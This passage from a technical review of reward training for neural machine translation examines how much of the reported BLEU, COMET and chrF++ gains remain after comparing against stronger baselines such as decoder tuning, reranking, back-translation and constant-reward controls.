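| Best setting for each model | 31.4 | 32.2 | +0.8 |
| Strongest setting of both ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$) | 27.2 | 29.5 | +2.3 |

With plain beam search, reward training appears to add 1.7 BLEU. Tuning the decoder adds 1.1 to the original model but only 0.2 to the reward-trained one, which reduces the gain to 0.8. Tuning two decoder settings, without further training, could therefore provide about half of the apparent gain. When both models use the same settings, the gain ranges from 0.8 to 2.3 across the whole grid, so a poor choice of settings could nearly triple it.

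Google's researchers attribute the overlap to reward training, which teaches the model to cover the source more fully because outputs that omit or add material score badly on BLEU and GLEU. The coverage penalty then has less to correct. The model does improve, but most of that improvement does not need reinforcement learning. The gain of 0.97 on the English–French test data already allows for the overlap, because the researchers used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$ there, which gives the best development score for both models.

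### A stronger training loss

The training loss of the comparison system matters too. Plain maximum-likelihood training pushes the probability of each reference word towards 1 and that of every other word towards 0, which can make a system overconfident. Label smoothing takes a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability from the reference word and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. It adds almost no computation and needs neither sampled translations nor a reward.

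Edunov and colleagues compared these two token-level losses with five sequence-level losses on German–English. For the sequence-level losses, the system generates 16 candidate translations of each source sentence by beam search and scores them against the reference with BLEU. Risk minimises the expected value of 1 − BLEU over the candidates, as MRT does, but does not include the reference among them. Sequence likelihood raises the probability of the highest-scoring candidate relative to the others. The three margin losses penalise the system when it ranks worse candidates above the best one or too close below it. All five also include the label-smoothed loss, with a weight of 0.3.

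| Training loss | BLEU, mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum likelihood | 31.78 | 0.07 |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 32.23 | 0.10 |
| Max-margin | 32.55 | 0.09 |
| Multi-margin | 32.59 | 0.07 |
| Sequence likelihood | 32.68 | 0.09 |
| Softmax-margin | 32.71 | 0.07 |
| Risk | 32.84 | 0.08 |

Risk gains 1.06 BLEU over plain maximum likelihood, of which label smoothing alone provides 0.45. The remaining 0.61 is far larger than the variation between runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.74. All five sequence-level losses beat label smoothing and finish within 0.29 BLEU of one another. Training on whole candidate translations therefore helped on this dataset, but the choice of loss mattered less. Training the system to imitate the best of its own candidates recovered about three quarters of the gain from Risk.

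Risk added 0.64 BLEU when it started from a label-smoothed system, but only 0.33 when it started from a system trained without label smoothing. The smaller gain, from 31.74 to 32.07, left the system below the 32.21 that label smoothing achieved with no reward. Edunov and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a system from fitting its training data too closely. A label-smoothed system spreads its probability more widely, which they think makes it a better starting point. Strengthening the comparison system therefore does not always reduce the gain from the reward.

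Regularisation also makes the German–English results of Bahdanau and colleagues harder to interpret, as they acknowledge. They noticed that training on the system's own outputs improved the validation score but slowed or even reversed progress on the training data. They suggest that varied outputs act like additional training data. With 153,000 sentence pairs, that effect could raise BLEU even if the reward carried little useful information.

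Overfitting is less of a concern on the 35.5 million English–French pairs, where Risk added 0.37 to the score, or 0.20 with self-attention. Ordinary token-level training on the part of the data closest to the news test set raised the self-attention system's score by 0.24, slightly more than Risk did. Using Risk on the same subset added another 0.21, bringing the score to 41.47. Risk therefore still gave a small gain in each stronger comparison, but Edunov and colleagues give no standard deviations for this dataset, and differences of this size could come from random variation between training runs.

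### Training choices on Transformers

Wu, Tian and colleagues tested which parts of the usual reward-training method matter on a Transformer. They used only translated sentence pairs for these tests and averaged at least five runs per setting.

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE on beam-search outputs | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
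| REINFORCE on sampled outputs | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| The same, with reward shaping | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| The same, with a learned reward baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
| Sampled outputs, shaping and a likelihood term | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Reward shaping rewards each word according to the change in BLEU it causes in the unfinished translation, so a good word can receive a higher reward than a bad one in the same sentence. It made almost no difference here. Subtracting a learned estimate of the average reward, as Ranzato and colleagues had done, also had almost no effect. The researchers think this is because a trained Transformer concentrates its probability on few translations, so a single sample already represents the average quite well.

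With REINFORCE, sampling outputs during training worked better than beam search, by 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU. Edunov and colleagues found the opposite with Risk, perhaps because the two methods use the outputs differently. Risk compares many candidates for one sentence, and beam search supplies good ones. REINFORCE learns from one output at a time, so if that output is always close to the system's current best guess, training is unlikely to find a better translation.

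The likelihood term had the largest effect of the later additions, accounting for 0.25 of the 0.46 gain in English–German, 0.16 of the 0.51 in English–Chinese and 0.32 of the 0.75 in Chinese–English. This term is the original training objective, so some of the total gain might come from further ordinary training at a low learning rate. The study has no comparison system that continued training with maximum likelihood alone. However, it tried weights from 0 to 0.9 for the likelihood term, and 0.3 worked best. If extra likelihood training explained the whole gain, the highest weights should have done at least as well.

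### Reranking with the reward metric

If a metric is good enough to serve as a reward, researchers can also use it for reranking, which needs no reward training. The translation system generates several candidates, and a separate scorer picks one. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) notes that the result depends on whether the candidates include a good translation and whether the scorer picks it. Generating more candidates makes a good one more likely but requires more computation for both generation and scoring. Reranking is a demanding comparison for reward training because it gives the original system the same information about quality. Any improvement over reranking therefore cannot come merely from having access to the metric.

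Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, made this comparison for English into German and French, on two datasets each. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained Transformer, and then either continued with PPO or generated 100 candidates per sentence and reranked them. With a quality-estimation metric, reranking simply takes the highest-scoring candidate. COMET needs a reference, which isn't available when translating new text, so minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates as substitutes:

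$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u\left(y^{(j)}, y\right)$$

Here $u(y^{(j)}, y)$ is the COMET score of candidate $y$ when candidate $y^{(j)}$ is used as the reference. The chosen translation is the one that agrees best with the other candidates, and finding it takes $N^2$ comparisons.

The averages below cover the four datasets, with COMET as both the reward and the reranking metric. Neither training nor selection used BLEURT, another learned metric.

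| System | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 36.3 | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| Reward training | 37.8 | 84.8 | 72.6 |
| MBR reranking | 35.2 | 86.6 | 74.2 |
| Reward training and MBR reranking | 37.2 | 86.2 | 73.7 |

Reranking raised COMET almost three times as much as reward training did. Adding reward training to MBR reranking lowered COMET on three of the four datasets and raised it by 0.1 on the other, so the COMET gain from reward training disappears when the baseline also uses reranking. Ramos and colleagues still favour reward training because it also improves BLEU, whereas reranking usually lowers it. They interpret the drop in BLEU as a sign that reranking overfits to COMET. The BLEURT scores don't fit this interpretation well, because they fell after reward training and rose after MBR on all four datasets. But BLEURT and COMET are both learned metrics and may share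 some errors, so the scores alone don't show which output is better.

A reward-trained system translates much faster than MBR. Translating the 2,999 sentences of one English–German test set took 5 minutes with the reward-trained system and 212 minutes with MBR. Reward training itself took 288 minutes, which the faster translation makes up for after about 4,200 sentences. On the other three datasets, this takes between 5,400 and 7,000 sentences. A public translation service handles far more than that, so a reward-trained system would be worth having even if its translations were only as good as MBR's. That result would show that reward training makes good translation faster, but not that it produces translations the original system could not.

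### GRPO against reranking and further supervised training

Recent work with language models shows the same dependence on decoding. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, first on example translations and then with GRPO. Their reward model is a language model that reads a group of candidate translations together and ranks them. They also used it to rerank four samples from each system. Another language model scored the translations from 0 to 100, and the scores below are averages over four Chinese–English and English–Chinese test sets.

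| How the output is chosen | Supervised only | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 75.07 | 84.36 | +9.29 |
| Most probable of four samples | 76.71 | 84.21 | +7.50 |
| Beam search | 80.19 | 84.63 | +4.44 |
| Reward model's choice of four samples | 80.38 | 85.53 | +5.15 |

Switching from random sampling to beam search cuts the gain by more than half, much as tuning the decoder did at Google ten years earlier, but a substantial gain remains. Even a single sample from the GRPO system scores 3.98 points higher than the supervised system does with reranking over four candidates. Reranking a larger set might narrow the gap; Ramos and colleagues used 100 candidates. Gains in BLEURT are smaller, averaging 1.00 with beam search, and on one Chinese–English test set the score drops from 68.18 to 67.54.

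The two systems were also trained on different data. The supervised stage used about 19,000 Chinese–English examples, whereas GRPO used about 150,000 in ten languages. To test whether this difference mattered, Yang and colleagues ran GRPO on Chinese–English data alone, using versions of the systems that write out their reasoning before translating. Averaged over the same four test sets, this system scored 7.2 points higher than the supervised one, and the system trained on all the data scored 8.0 points higher. The additional languages therefore explain little of the improvement in translation between Chinese and English.

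They matter much more for the paper's largest result, a gain of 15.9 points when translating from English into seven European languages. The supervised comparison system had been fine-tuned only on Chinese and English. It scored 67.9, below the 72.5 of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the fine-tuning may have made it worse at other languages. TowerInstruct, a multilingual translation model without reward training, scored 82.7, close to the GRPO system's 83.9. TowerInstruct is almost twice as large and has a different base model, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but it suggests that supervised training on the right languages could produce much of the gain.

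*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) comes closer to comparing GRPO with further supervised tuning. Its reward is the consensus measure used in MBR decoding, which scores an output highly if it agrees with the others sampled for the same sentence. The same measure can pick translations for supervised training, which gives both methods the same kind of information. Averaged over six translation settings, the two GRPO variants reached COMET scores of 0.748 and 0.719, on a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect translation. MBR decoding scored 0.711, and a system fine-tuned on MBR's outputs scored 0.672. Here GRPO beat supervised tuning, and it matched or exceeded MBR decoding without generating many candidates for each new sentence.

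These results do not establish how GRPO and supervised tuning would compare with equal computation. GRPO generates new outputs as the system changes, while supervised tuning usually works from a set chosen in advance. Edunov and colleagues measured this trade-off in their own setting. Risk training with fresh candidates gained 0.64 BLEU over label smoothing, against 0.23 with candidates generated once before training, but training on the fixed candidates processed data 26 times as fast. With the same computing budget, a researcher could have generated new candidates several times or trained a larger network.

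### Requirements for a fair comparison

The comparison system should continue ordinary training for as many steps as the reward stage lasts, with the same optimiser, learning rate and dropout. Equal steps still favour the reward-trained system somewhat, because each of its steps takes more computation. On the same cluster, Shen and colleagues processed 20,000 batches an hour with maximum likelihood and 13,000 with MRT. A comparison at equal computing time is therefore more useful in practice. Their maximum-likelihood system reached its best BLEU score after about 20 hours and then declined sharply, so researchers should keep the version that does best on development data and use label smoothing or a similar safeguard against overfitting.

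Researchers should then tune the decoder for each system separately, again on development data. If the reward metric is available when the system is in use, they should also compare reinforcement learning with reranking by that metric and report the running time of both methods.

The reward-trained system and its baseline should also use the same data, filtered in the same way. On one English–French dataset, Ramos and colleagues raised BLEU from 31.49 to 35.47 by training on the full, noisy data with BLEU as the reward. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning on the 300,000 sentence pairs ranked highest by quality estimation reached 35.62. Reward training on those pairs then added 0.64, about a sixth of the gain from reward training on the full data. The same applies to single-language text, since Wu, Tian and colleagues found that adding it to ordinary training improved Chinese–English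 translation more than reward training on the translated pairs did.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain. The best of Google's eight English–French models scored 0.42 BLEU above their average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 BLEU between runs. With that much variation, measuring a gain to within 0.2 BLEU either way takes about 17 runs of each system. With the standard deviation of 0.09 typical of the German–English experiments by Edunov and colleagues, two runs of each would be enough. For the gains of 0.2 to 0.8 BLEU that remain over strong systems, a single run of each is often not enough evidence.

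## Adding back-translation and other monolingual data

Systems that use monolingual data, meaning text in one language without translations, are a demanding baseline for reward training. Back-translation turns this text into ordinary training pairs that researchers generate once and can reuse, whereas reward training samples and scores new outputs throughout. The two methods may also help for the same reason, since the varied outputs of reward training may act like extra training data. If their benefits overlap, a gain measured on a system trained only on parallel data (translated sentence pairs) overstates what reward training would add to a system that also uses monolingual text.

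Back-translation can produce large gains. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), researchers at Facebook added 24 million back-translated sentences to 5.2 million English–German sentence pairs. Average BLEU over five test sets rose from 31.00 to 33.51. This gain of 2.51 is more than five times the 0.46 that reward training added to an English–German Transformer in the previous section. Training time on 128 graphics processors rose from 3 hours and 20 minutes to about 10 hours, not counting the time spent on back-translation.

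The result depended heavily on how the reverse system chose its output. Random sampling gave the gain of 2.51, even though its sentences were often less accurate, while beam search gave only 0.78. The researchers attribute this to beam search producing very regular sentences, which give the final system little to learn from. A comparison system can therefore be weak even if it uses back-translation.

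### Rewards for text without a translation

A BLEU reward needs a source sentence to translate and a reference to compare the output with, but monolingual text provides only one of them. Wu, Tian and colleagues generated the missing side by machine for Chinese–English, where they had 24 million sentence pairs, 4 million monolingual Chinese sentences and 7 million monolingual English ones.

For a Chinese sentence, the already trained system produces a translation with beam search, which serves as a pseudo-reference. During reward training, the system samples another translation of the sentence, and the reward is that translation's BLEU score against the pseudo-reference. For an English sentence, back-translation supplies the Chinese source. The main system translates this source into English, and the reward is the translation's BLEU score against the original sentence.

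With English monolingual text, the reward compares the system's output with natural English, though the machine-made Chinese source may not match its meaning. With Chinese text, the reward compares the output with a pseudo-reference, which is the system's own earlier translation, including its mistakes. A correct translation scores badly if the pseudo-reference is wrong, so this reward mainly trains the system to sample what it would already have found by beam search. Ordinary training on pseudo-references has the same limitation.

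### How the gain changes with more data

The researchers first trained a system on each combination of data by maximum likelihood, then continued with reward training on the same data.

| Data used in both stages | BLEU before reward training | After | Gain on test data | Gain on development data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 24.29 | 25.04 | +0.75 | +0.55 |
| Parallel data and back-translated English text | 25.24 | 25.58 | +0.34 | +0.27 |
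| Parallel data and Chinese text with pseudo-references | 25.31 | 25.60 | +0.29 | +0.27 |
| All of these | 26.13 | 26.73 | +0.60 | +0.32 |

Adding either kind of monolingual text alone cuts the test gain from reinforcement learning by more than half. Adding both brings the gain back up to 0.60, so the test scores do not show the reward becoming steadily less useful as data increases. On the development data, however, the gain rises only from 0.27 to 0.32. The researchers also used the development data to choose their settings, so neither column is decisive.

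Random variation could also explain the recovery. The paper gives no standard deviations, but in the studies covered in the previous section they were about 0.09 to 0.3 BLEU between training runs. With five runs per system, the 0.31 difference between the gains of 0.29 and 0.60 would have a 95% margin of error of 0.16 if the standard deviation were 0.09, and 0.53 if it were 0.3. Wu, Tian and colleagues report that the 0.60 gain is statistically significant, but that only means it is unlikely to be zero, not that it is larger than 0.29.

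Under ordinary training, the English text added 0.95 BLEU, the Chinese text 1.02 and both together 1.84, while reward training on the parallel data added 0.75. These gains came from a fairly small amount of text compared with the Facebook researchers' English–German work, which used up to 226 million back-translated sentences. The Chinese–English results don't show how much reward training would add to a system trained on that much data.

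### The headline gain of 1.5 BLEU

The paper's abstract and introduction emphasise a new best result on Chinese–English, nearly 1.5 BLEU above a Transformer with back-translation. That comparison system had not used the Chinese text, however, so the improvement has two parts:

$$26.73 - 25.24 = \underbrace{(26.13 - 25.24)}_{\text{Chinese text: } 0.89} + \underbrace{(26.73 - 26.13)}_{\text{reward: } 0.60}$$

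Ordinary training on the extra Chinese text accounts for 0.89 of the 1.49-point gain, which leaves 0.60 points (40%) for the reward. The split depends on which is added first, because the two improvements interact. When the reward is added to the back-translation system first, it contributes 0.34 points (23%), and the Chinese text contributes the remaining 1.15.

Other experiments in the paper introduced new text only in the reward stage. The last column below gives the score of a system trained on all the same data by maximum likelihood alone.

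| Data in ordinary training | New text in the reward stage | BLEU before reward training | After | Ordinary training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | English | 24.29 | 25.15 | 25.24 |
| Parallel | Chinese | 24.29 | 25.22 | 25.31 |
| Parallel and Chinese | English | 25.31 | 25.72 | 26.13 |
| Parallel and English | Chinese | 25.24 | 25.92 | 26.13 |

The gain of 0.68 in the last row can't be credited to reward training alone, because the system also received 4 million new sentences. Ordinary training on the same data gains 0.89. In all four rows, the system trained without a reward scores higher. This doesn't prove that the reward does harm, because ordinary training used all the data from the start, while the reward stage introduced the new text late and at a low learning rate. A fairer test would introduce the text at the same late stage without a reward.

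### BLEU and human ratings of back-translation

Wu, Tian and colleagues tested monolingual text in one translation direction and reported only BLEU. Human ratings are especially important here because BLEU is a poor guide to the effects of monolingual text.

The difficulty comes partly from the test sets. Before 2019, the annual WMT contest used the same sentence pairs for both translation directions, so a Chinese–English test set could include sentences first written in English, with a human translation as the Chinese "source". Such translations tend to be simpler and more standardised than natural text, a style called translationese.

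Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, evaluated the two kinds of sentence separately. They compared systems with and without back-translation in four translation directions, using 500 sentences of each kind per direction. Professional translators scored every output from 1 to 100, with three judgements per sentence. The table shows how much back-translation changed BLEU and the human scores. The researchers standardised the human scores for each rater, so a change of 1 is one standard deviation of that rater's scores.

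| Direction | BLEU, natural source | Human score, natural source | BLEU, translated source | Human score, translated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German–English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English–Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian–English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

With natural source text, the case that matters to most users, BLEU fell in three of four translation directions while human scores rose in all four. Google found the reverse for reward training in 2016. With translated source text, BLEU rose by 6 to 10 points, but human scores improved no more than they did with natural source text.

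The researchers attribute the disagreement to fluency. When the source is natural, the reference is a translation, so output that sounds more natural than a translation doesn't earn a higher BLEU score for it. To test this explanation, they trained a separate language model on each system's German output and measured how well it predicted other German text. Perplexity, where lower means better prediction, was almost equal on human translations, at 36.8 with back-translation and 37.2 without. On text first written in German, it was 57.4 with back-translation and 82.2 without, so the back-translation system's output was closer to natural German. Native speakers who saw only the German outputs judged the back-translation system more fluent in 50 comparisons and the other system more fluent in 33.

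BLEU can therefore understate the quality of a comparison system that uses back-translation. If reward training then raises BLEU by making the output more like the reference translations, it could reduce the fluency that readers noticed. This is less likely when Wu, Tian and colleagues train on back-translated text, because the reference there is natural English, but their parallel data probably contain many translated references.

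The Chinese text raises a different concern. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2019) compared back-translation with forward translation, which trains a system on its own translations of source text, for French–English. Four native English speakers rated fluency and adequacy (how much of the reference's meaning a translation keeps) from 1 to 5. The results below are for sentences first written in French, with BLEU averaged over six test sets.

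| Training data | BLEU | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel only | 37.25 | 3.87 | 4.18 |
| With back-translation | 36.03 | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| With forward translation | 37.95 | 3.60 | 4.10 |

The higher a system's BLEU score, the lower its fluency. The differences in adequacy are small enough that they could be due to chance. So the 0.89 BLEU that the Chinese text added to the headline result may not be an improvement for readers. However, Bogoychev and Sennrich generated their training translations by random sampling, which puts more errors into the text that the system learns to imitate. Wu, Tian and colleagues used beam search and combined the Chinese text with back-translation, so the loss of fluency may have been smaller.

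### Round-trip rewards

Reward training can also replace back-translation as the way to use monolingual text. In 2016, Xia, He and colleagues, in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, trained an English–French system and a French–English system together. The first translates an English sentence $x$ into French, giving $y$, and the reward is

$$r = \alpha \log P_{\text{LM}}(y) + (1-\alpha) \log q_\phi(x \mid y)$$

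Here $P_{\text{LM}}$ is a French language model, which scores natural French more highly, and $q_\phi(x \mid y)$ is the French–English system's probability of recovering the original sentence. $\alpha$ was 0.005, so the reward depended mostly on the round trip. The same procedure runs in the other direction, starting from French text.

| Training | English–French, 12 million pairs | French–English, 12 million pairs | English–French, 10% of pairs | French–English, 10% of pairs |
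|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 29.92 | 27.49 | 25.32 | 22.27 |
| With machine-translated monolingual text | 30.40 | 27.66 | 25.63 | 23.24 |
| Dual learning | 32.06 | 29.78 | 28.73 | 27.50 |

Dual learning beat back-translation, a simpler way to use monolingual text, by 1.7 to 4.3 BLEU, with the largest margin when parallel data were scarce. But back-translation gained very little in this experiment. Two years later, the Facebook researchers gained 2.7 BLEU from it on the same English–French test set, using a stronger network and 31 million monolingual sentences.

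Dual learning also contains back-translation. The policy gradient applies only to the system making the outward translation. The system translating back receives the update

$$(1-\alpha)\, \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(x \mid y)$$

which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training with a machine-made source $y$ and a human-written target $x$. Since the procedure runs in both directions, each system learns from new back-translations as well as from rewards, and the comparison does not separate the two.

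Like dual learning, iterative back-translation alternates between two translation systems, but it uses no reward. Each system in turn produces training data for the other, so the synthetic sentences improve as the systems do. In controlled experiments on German–English and Turkish–English, Xu, Niu and Carpuat (*Dual Reconstruction*, 2020) found that iterative back-translation produced better translations than dual learning. Their analysis and results suggest that neither the policy gradient nor the language-model reward is necessary. The advantage that Xia, He and colleagues found may therefore come more from repeated back-translation than from reinforcement learning.

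### Low-resource languages

For languages with little parallel data, back-translation has to rely on a weaker reverse system. Moderate differences in the reverse system's quality have little effect on the final system. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015), a difference of 6 BLEU between reverse systems changed the final English–German system's score by only 0.6 to 0.7 BLEU. The effect can be much larger when the reverse system is very weak. Bogoychev and Sennrich trained Estonian–English systems on back-translations from reverse systems that scored 12 and 18 BLEU, and the final systems differed by 4.7 BLEU on average. Another way to use monolingual text might therefore help low-resource languages most.

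Attia and Fikri tested their round-trip reward on six languages, including Russian and Dyula, a West African language. They started from two sizes of NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, and measured round-trip similarity with chrF++. They compared GRPO on this reward with back-translation and with ordinary likelihood training on the same kind of round trip. The scores are average chrF++ for translation out of English.

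| Training | NLLB, 600 million parameters | NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.46 | 35.47 |
| Round trips with ordinary likelihood | 35.15 | 37.17 |
| Back-translation | 36.18 | 38.38 |
| Round trips with GRPO | 36.49 | 38.18 |

The first row is recalculated from the scores for each language, which do not match the averages printed in the paper. GRPO gains about 3.0 points with the smaller model and 2.7 with the larger. Training with ordinary likelihood on round trips achieves more than half of each gain, but GRPO adds at least another point on average and scores higher for every language with both models. The reward therefore seems to help beyond the effect of practice on new sentences.

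Attia and Fikri's round-trip method has no clear advantage over back-translation. It leads by 0.31 points with the smaller model and trails by 0.20 with the larger. The lead comes entirely from Dyula, and averaged over the other five languages, back-translation is ahead by 0.10 with the smaller model and 0.66 with the larger. Attia and Fikri list as an advantage that their method does not need translation into English as a separate resource, but its round trips use the same NLLB model for that step. The more practical advantage is that it needs only English text, while back-translation needs text in the low-resource language.

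GRPO and the new back-translation both start from NLLB models, which had already been trained with back-translated monolingual text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced these models, describes generating back-translations with neural and statistical systems for the translation directions expected to benefit most. New back-translation still added 2.7 to 2.9 points, perhaps because the new text came from the same dataset as the test sentences. Attia and Fikri treat GRPO and back-translation as alternatives, so they do not measure how much GRPO would add after the new back-translation. They also report no human ratings.

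*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* also starts from NLLB, but scores each translation directly, using quality estimation and how similar its meaning is to the source's. It covers 13 languages and compares GRPO with supervised training rather than with back-translation. Both methods used the same 997 or so English sentences, but only supervised training had their human translations. With the smaller model, GRPO gained 1.67 chrF++ on average, compared with 1.13 for one pass of supervised training and 2.08 for three. GRPO therefore achieved about 80% of the gain from three supervised passes without using any human translations. But translating a thousand sentences is a modest expense for many languages, and three passes of training on those translations gave the better result.

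Because English text is almost unlimited, the researchers also ran GRPO on 10,000 news sentences. On a news test set, the smaller model gained 1.08 on average, about the same as the 1.05 from supervised training on the original thousand pairs. But longer training was unstable. For Tibetan, the rewards for the sampled translations became almost identical, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the updates far too large, and the score fell from above 20 chrF++ to below 2. The researchers recommend keeping the version that performs best on held-out sentences, but measuring performance with chrF++ again requires some human translations.

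## Replacing the reward with a constant to see whether it caused the gain

A reward-trained system can beat a strong comparison system trained on the same text even if the reward contributed little to the gain. The reward stage also adds training steps and trains the system on its own outputs, and either might raise BLEU. To separate these effects, researchers can repeat the training with the same reward, usually 1, for every output. The system still samples translations of the same sentences and updates after each one, but good and bad translations now count equally. If BLEU rises as much as before, the reward's information about quality did not produce the gain.

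### The same gain from a constant reward

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran this control on a German–English Transformer. They trained it by maximum likelihood on data from the 2015 WMT contest, then with REINFORCE on sentences from the same data. To set the reward for a word, they sampled 20 ways to finish the sentence from that point and averaged the resulting BLEU scores.

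| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 30.31 |
| REINFORCE with a BLEU reward | 30.73 |
| REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

Several other reward functions scored between 30.73 and 30.84 BLEU, and the researchers describe the improvement as very stable across runs and starting systems. In this experiment, rewards that reflected translation quality scored at most 0.12 BLEU higher than a constant reward.

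The gain from the constant reward is itself odd. A constant reward produces an average update of zero, by the same identity that justifies subtracting the mean reward, so over many samples the system should stay roughly the same.

### The peakiness effect

Choshen and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from peakiness, the amount of probability a system puts on its few most likely next words. Suppose that only two words can come next, "big" with probability 0.8 and "large" with 0.2. The network gives each word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. With a reward of 1 and step size $\eta$, sampling "big" widens the gap between the raw scores by $0.4\eta$, and sampling "large" narrows it by $1.6\eta$. The average change is

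$$0.8 \times 0.4\eta - 0.2 \times 1.6\eta = 0$$

Four updates in five make the likelier word even likelier, and the fifth is large enough to reverse them. But a real system chooses among some 30,000 words and rarely encounters the same context more than a few times. In most contexts, it therefore samples only words that were already likely and never makes the large update that would reverse the others.

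To measure the effect, the researchers took 10,000 next-word distributions from a trained Transformer and applied one REINFORCE step with a constant reward to each. The ten most likely words gained probability in the vast majority of cases. Average entropy, which is lower when probability is concentrated on fewer words, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. In the full translation system, training with the BLEU reward lowered average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82.

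It is less clear why a peakier system should score higher. If the most likely word becomes more likely, greedy search still chooses it and the translation doesn't change. Beam search compares whole sentences, so it may choose differently. Training with either reward also made more reference words rank first, so some individual choices did change. Choshen and colleagues point to earlier work on text generation in which sharpening the distribution gave gains similar to those from reward-based training. This makes peakiness a plausible cause, but they did not test it separately by sharpening their translation system's distribution without training the system.

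### How far a correct word can rise

A second simulation tested whether REINFORCE can correct a system's mistakes at all. It gave a reward of 2 for the correct next word, 1 for each of the ten words that were initially most likely, and 0 for all others. This imitates a decent system whose most likely words are acceptable but not the best. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 50,000 steps each, and extended some runs to a million steps.

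The correct word became the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. A word with a probability of one in a thousand is sampled only about once in a thousand draws, and in the meantime the ten acceptable words are still being rewarded.

The full translation system showed a similar pattern. Before reward training, it already ranked the reference word first in about two thirds of contexts. The word ranked second or third in roughly another sixth, where REINFORCE had a realistic chance of promoting it, and fourth or lower in the rest. After training, more reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change further down the top ten. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reward training mostly adjusts choices among words that are already likely,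 which reranking might do more easily.

The simulation favours REINFORCE in that the reward contains no noise and the system visits one context far more often than it would in real training. But it also puts REINFORCE at a disadvantage in two ways. It excludes the sharing of parameters across contexts, which means that what a real network learns from one sentence can carry over to another. It also doesn't subtract the mean reward, so the reward of 1 for wrong words strengthens them whenever they come up. The researchers found that REINFORCE converged faster in simulations with rewards centred on zero.

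### A counterexample for minimum risk training

MRT compares several outputs at once, and in the simulations it made the system only slightly peakier. It was no better at promoting correct words from third place or below. Choshen and colleagues also proved that MRT does not, in general, maximise the expected reward. Their example has three possible outputs, whose probabilities depend on a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

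| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is

$$R(\theta) = \theta + 0.5\,(1 - \theta - 2\theta^2) = 0.5625 - (\theta - 0.25)^2$$

and it is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. MRT with two samples per update instead settles near $\theta = 0.295$, because it compares only the outputs in each small set.

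The proof is correct, but the loss is tiny. At 0.295 the expected reward is about 0.5605, which is 0.002 (0.4%) below the maximum. A system that starts near $\theta = 0$, where the expected reward is 0.5, gets about 97% of the possible improvement. The researchers add that rescaling the parameter can put the two solutions arbitrarily far apart, but rescaling doesn't change the probabilities of the three outputs or the expected reward, so the loss is still 0.002. Other examples may lose more, but this one gives no reason to expect poor translations from MRT.

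### Constant rewards under domain change

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the control in two settings, both with BLEU rewards on German–English TED talks. In one, they had first trained the system on the same talks by maximum likelihood. In the other, they had trained it on the 2015 WMT data, so the talks were a new domain. The table shows BLEU scores with a beam of five, averaged over three runs, and the relative rise in the probability of the most likely next word, which is one measure of peakiness.

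| Training | BLEU, same domain | Rise in peakiness | BLEU, new domain | Rise in peakiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| Plain policy gradient | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| Rewards rescaled to −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 24% | 23.50 | 88% |
| Mean-reward subtraction | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |
| The same, with slightly less varied sampling | 34.51 | 30% | 24.86 | 95% |
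| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |
| Supervised tuning on the references | – | – | 29.38 | 25% |

When the domain changes, policy gradient gains up to 4.51 BLEU and minimum risk training (MRT) gains 6.73, while a constant reward gains nothing. But the constant reward makes the model's output distribution more peaked than any other method does, so peakiness alone can't explain the gains. Supervised tuning gains the most and raises peakiness the least. The average probability of the reference words fell by 0.12 with the constant reward but rose by about 0.10 with plain policy gradient and 0.13 with MRT.

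The same-domain result is a weaker test. The constant reward raised peakiness by only 1%, compared with 25% for the BLEU reward, so the control barely changed the system and can't show what a larger increase would have done. Plain policy gradient, the fairest comparison because it also leaves the rewards uncentred, gained only 0.12 BLEU, and even MRT, the best method, gained only 0.56.

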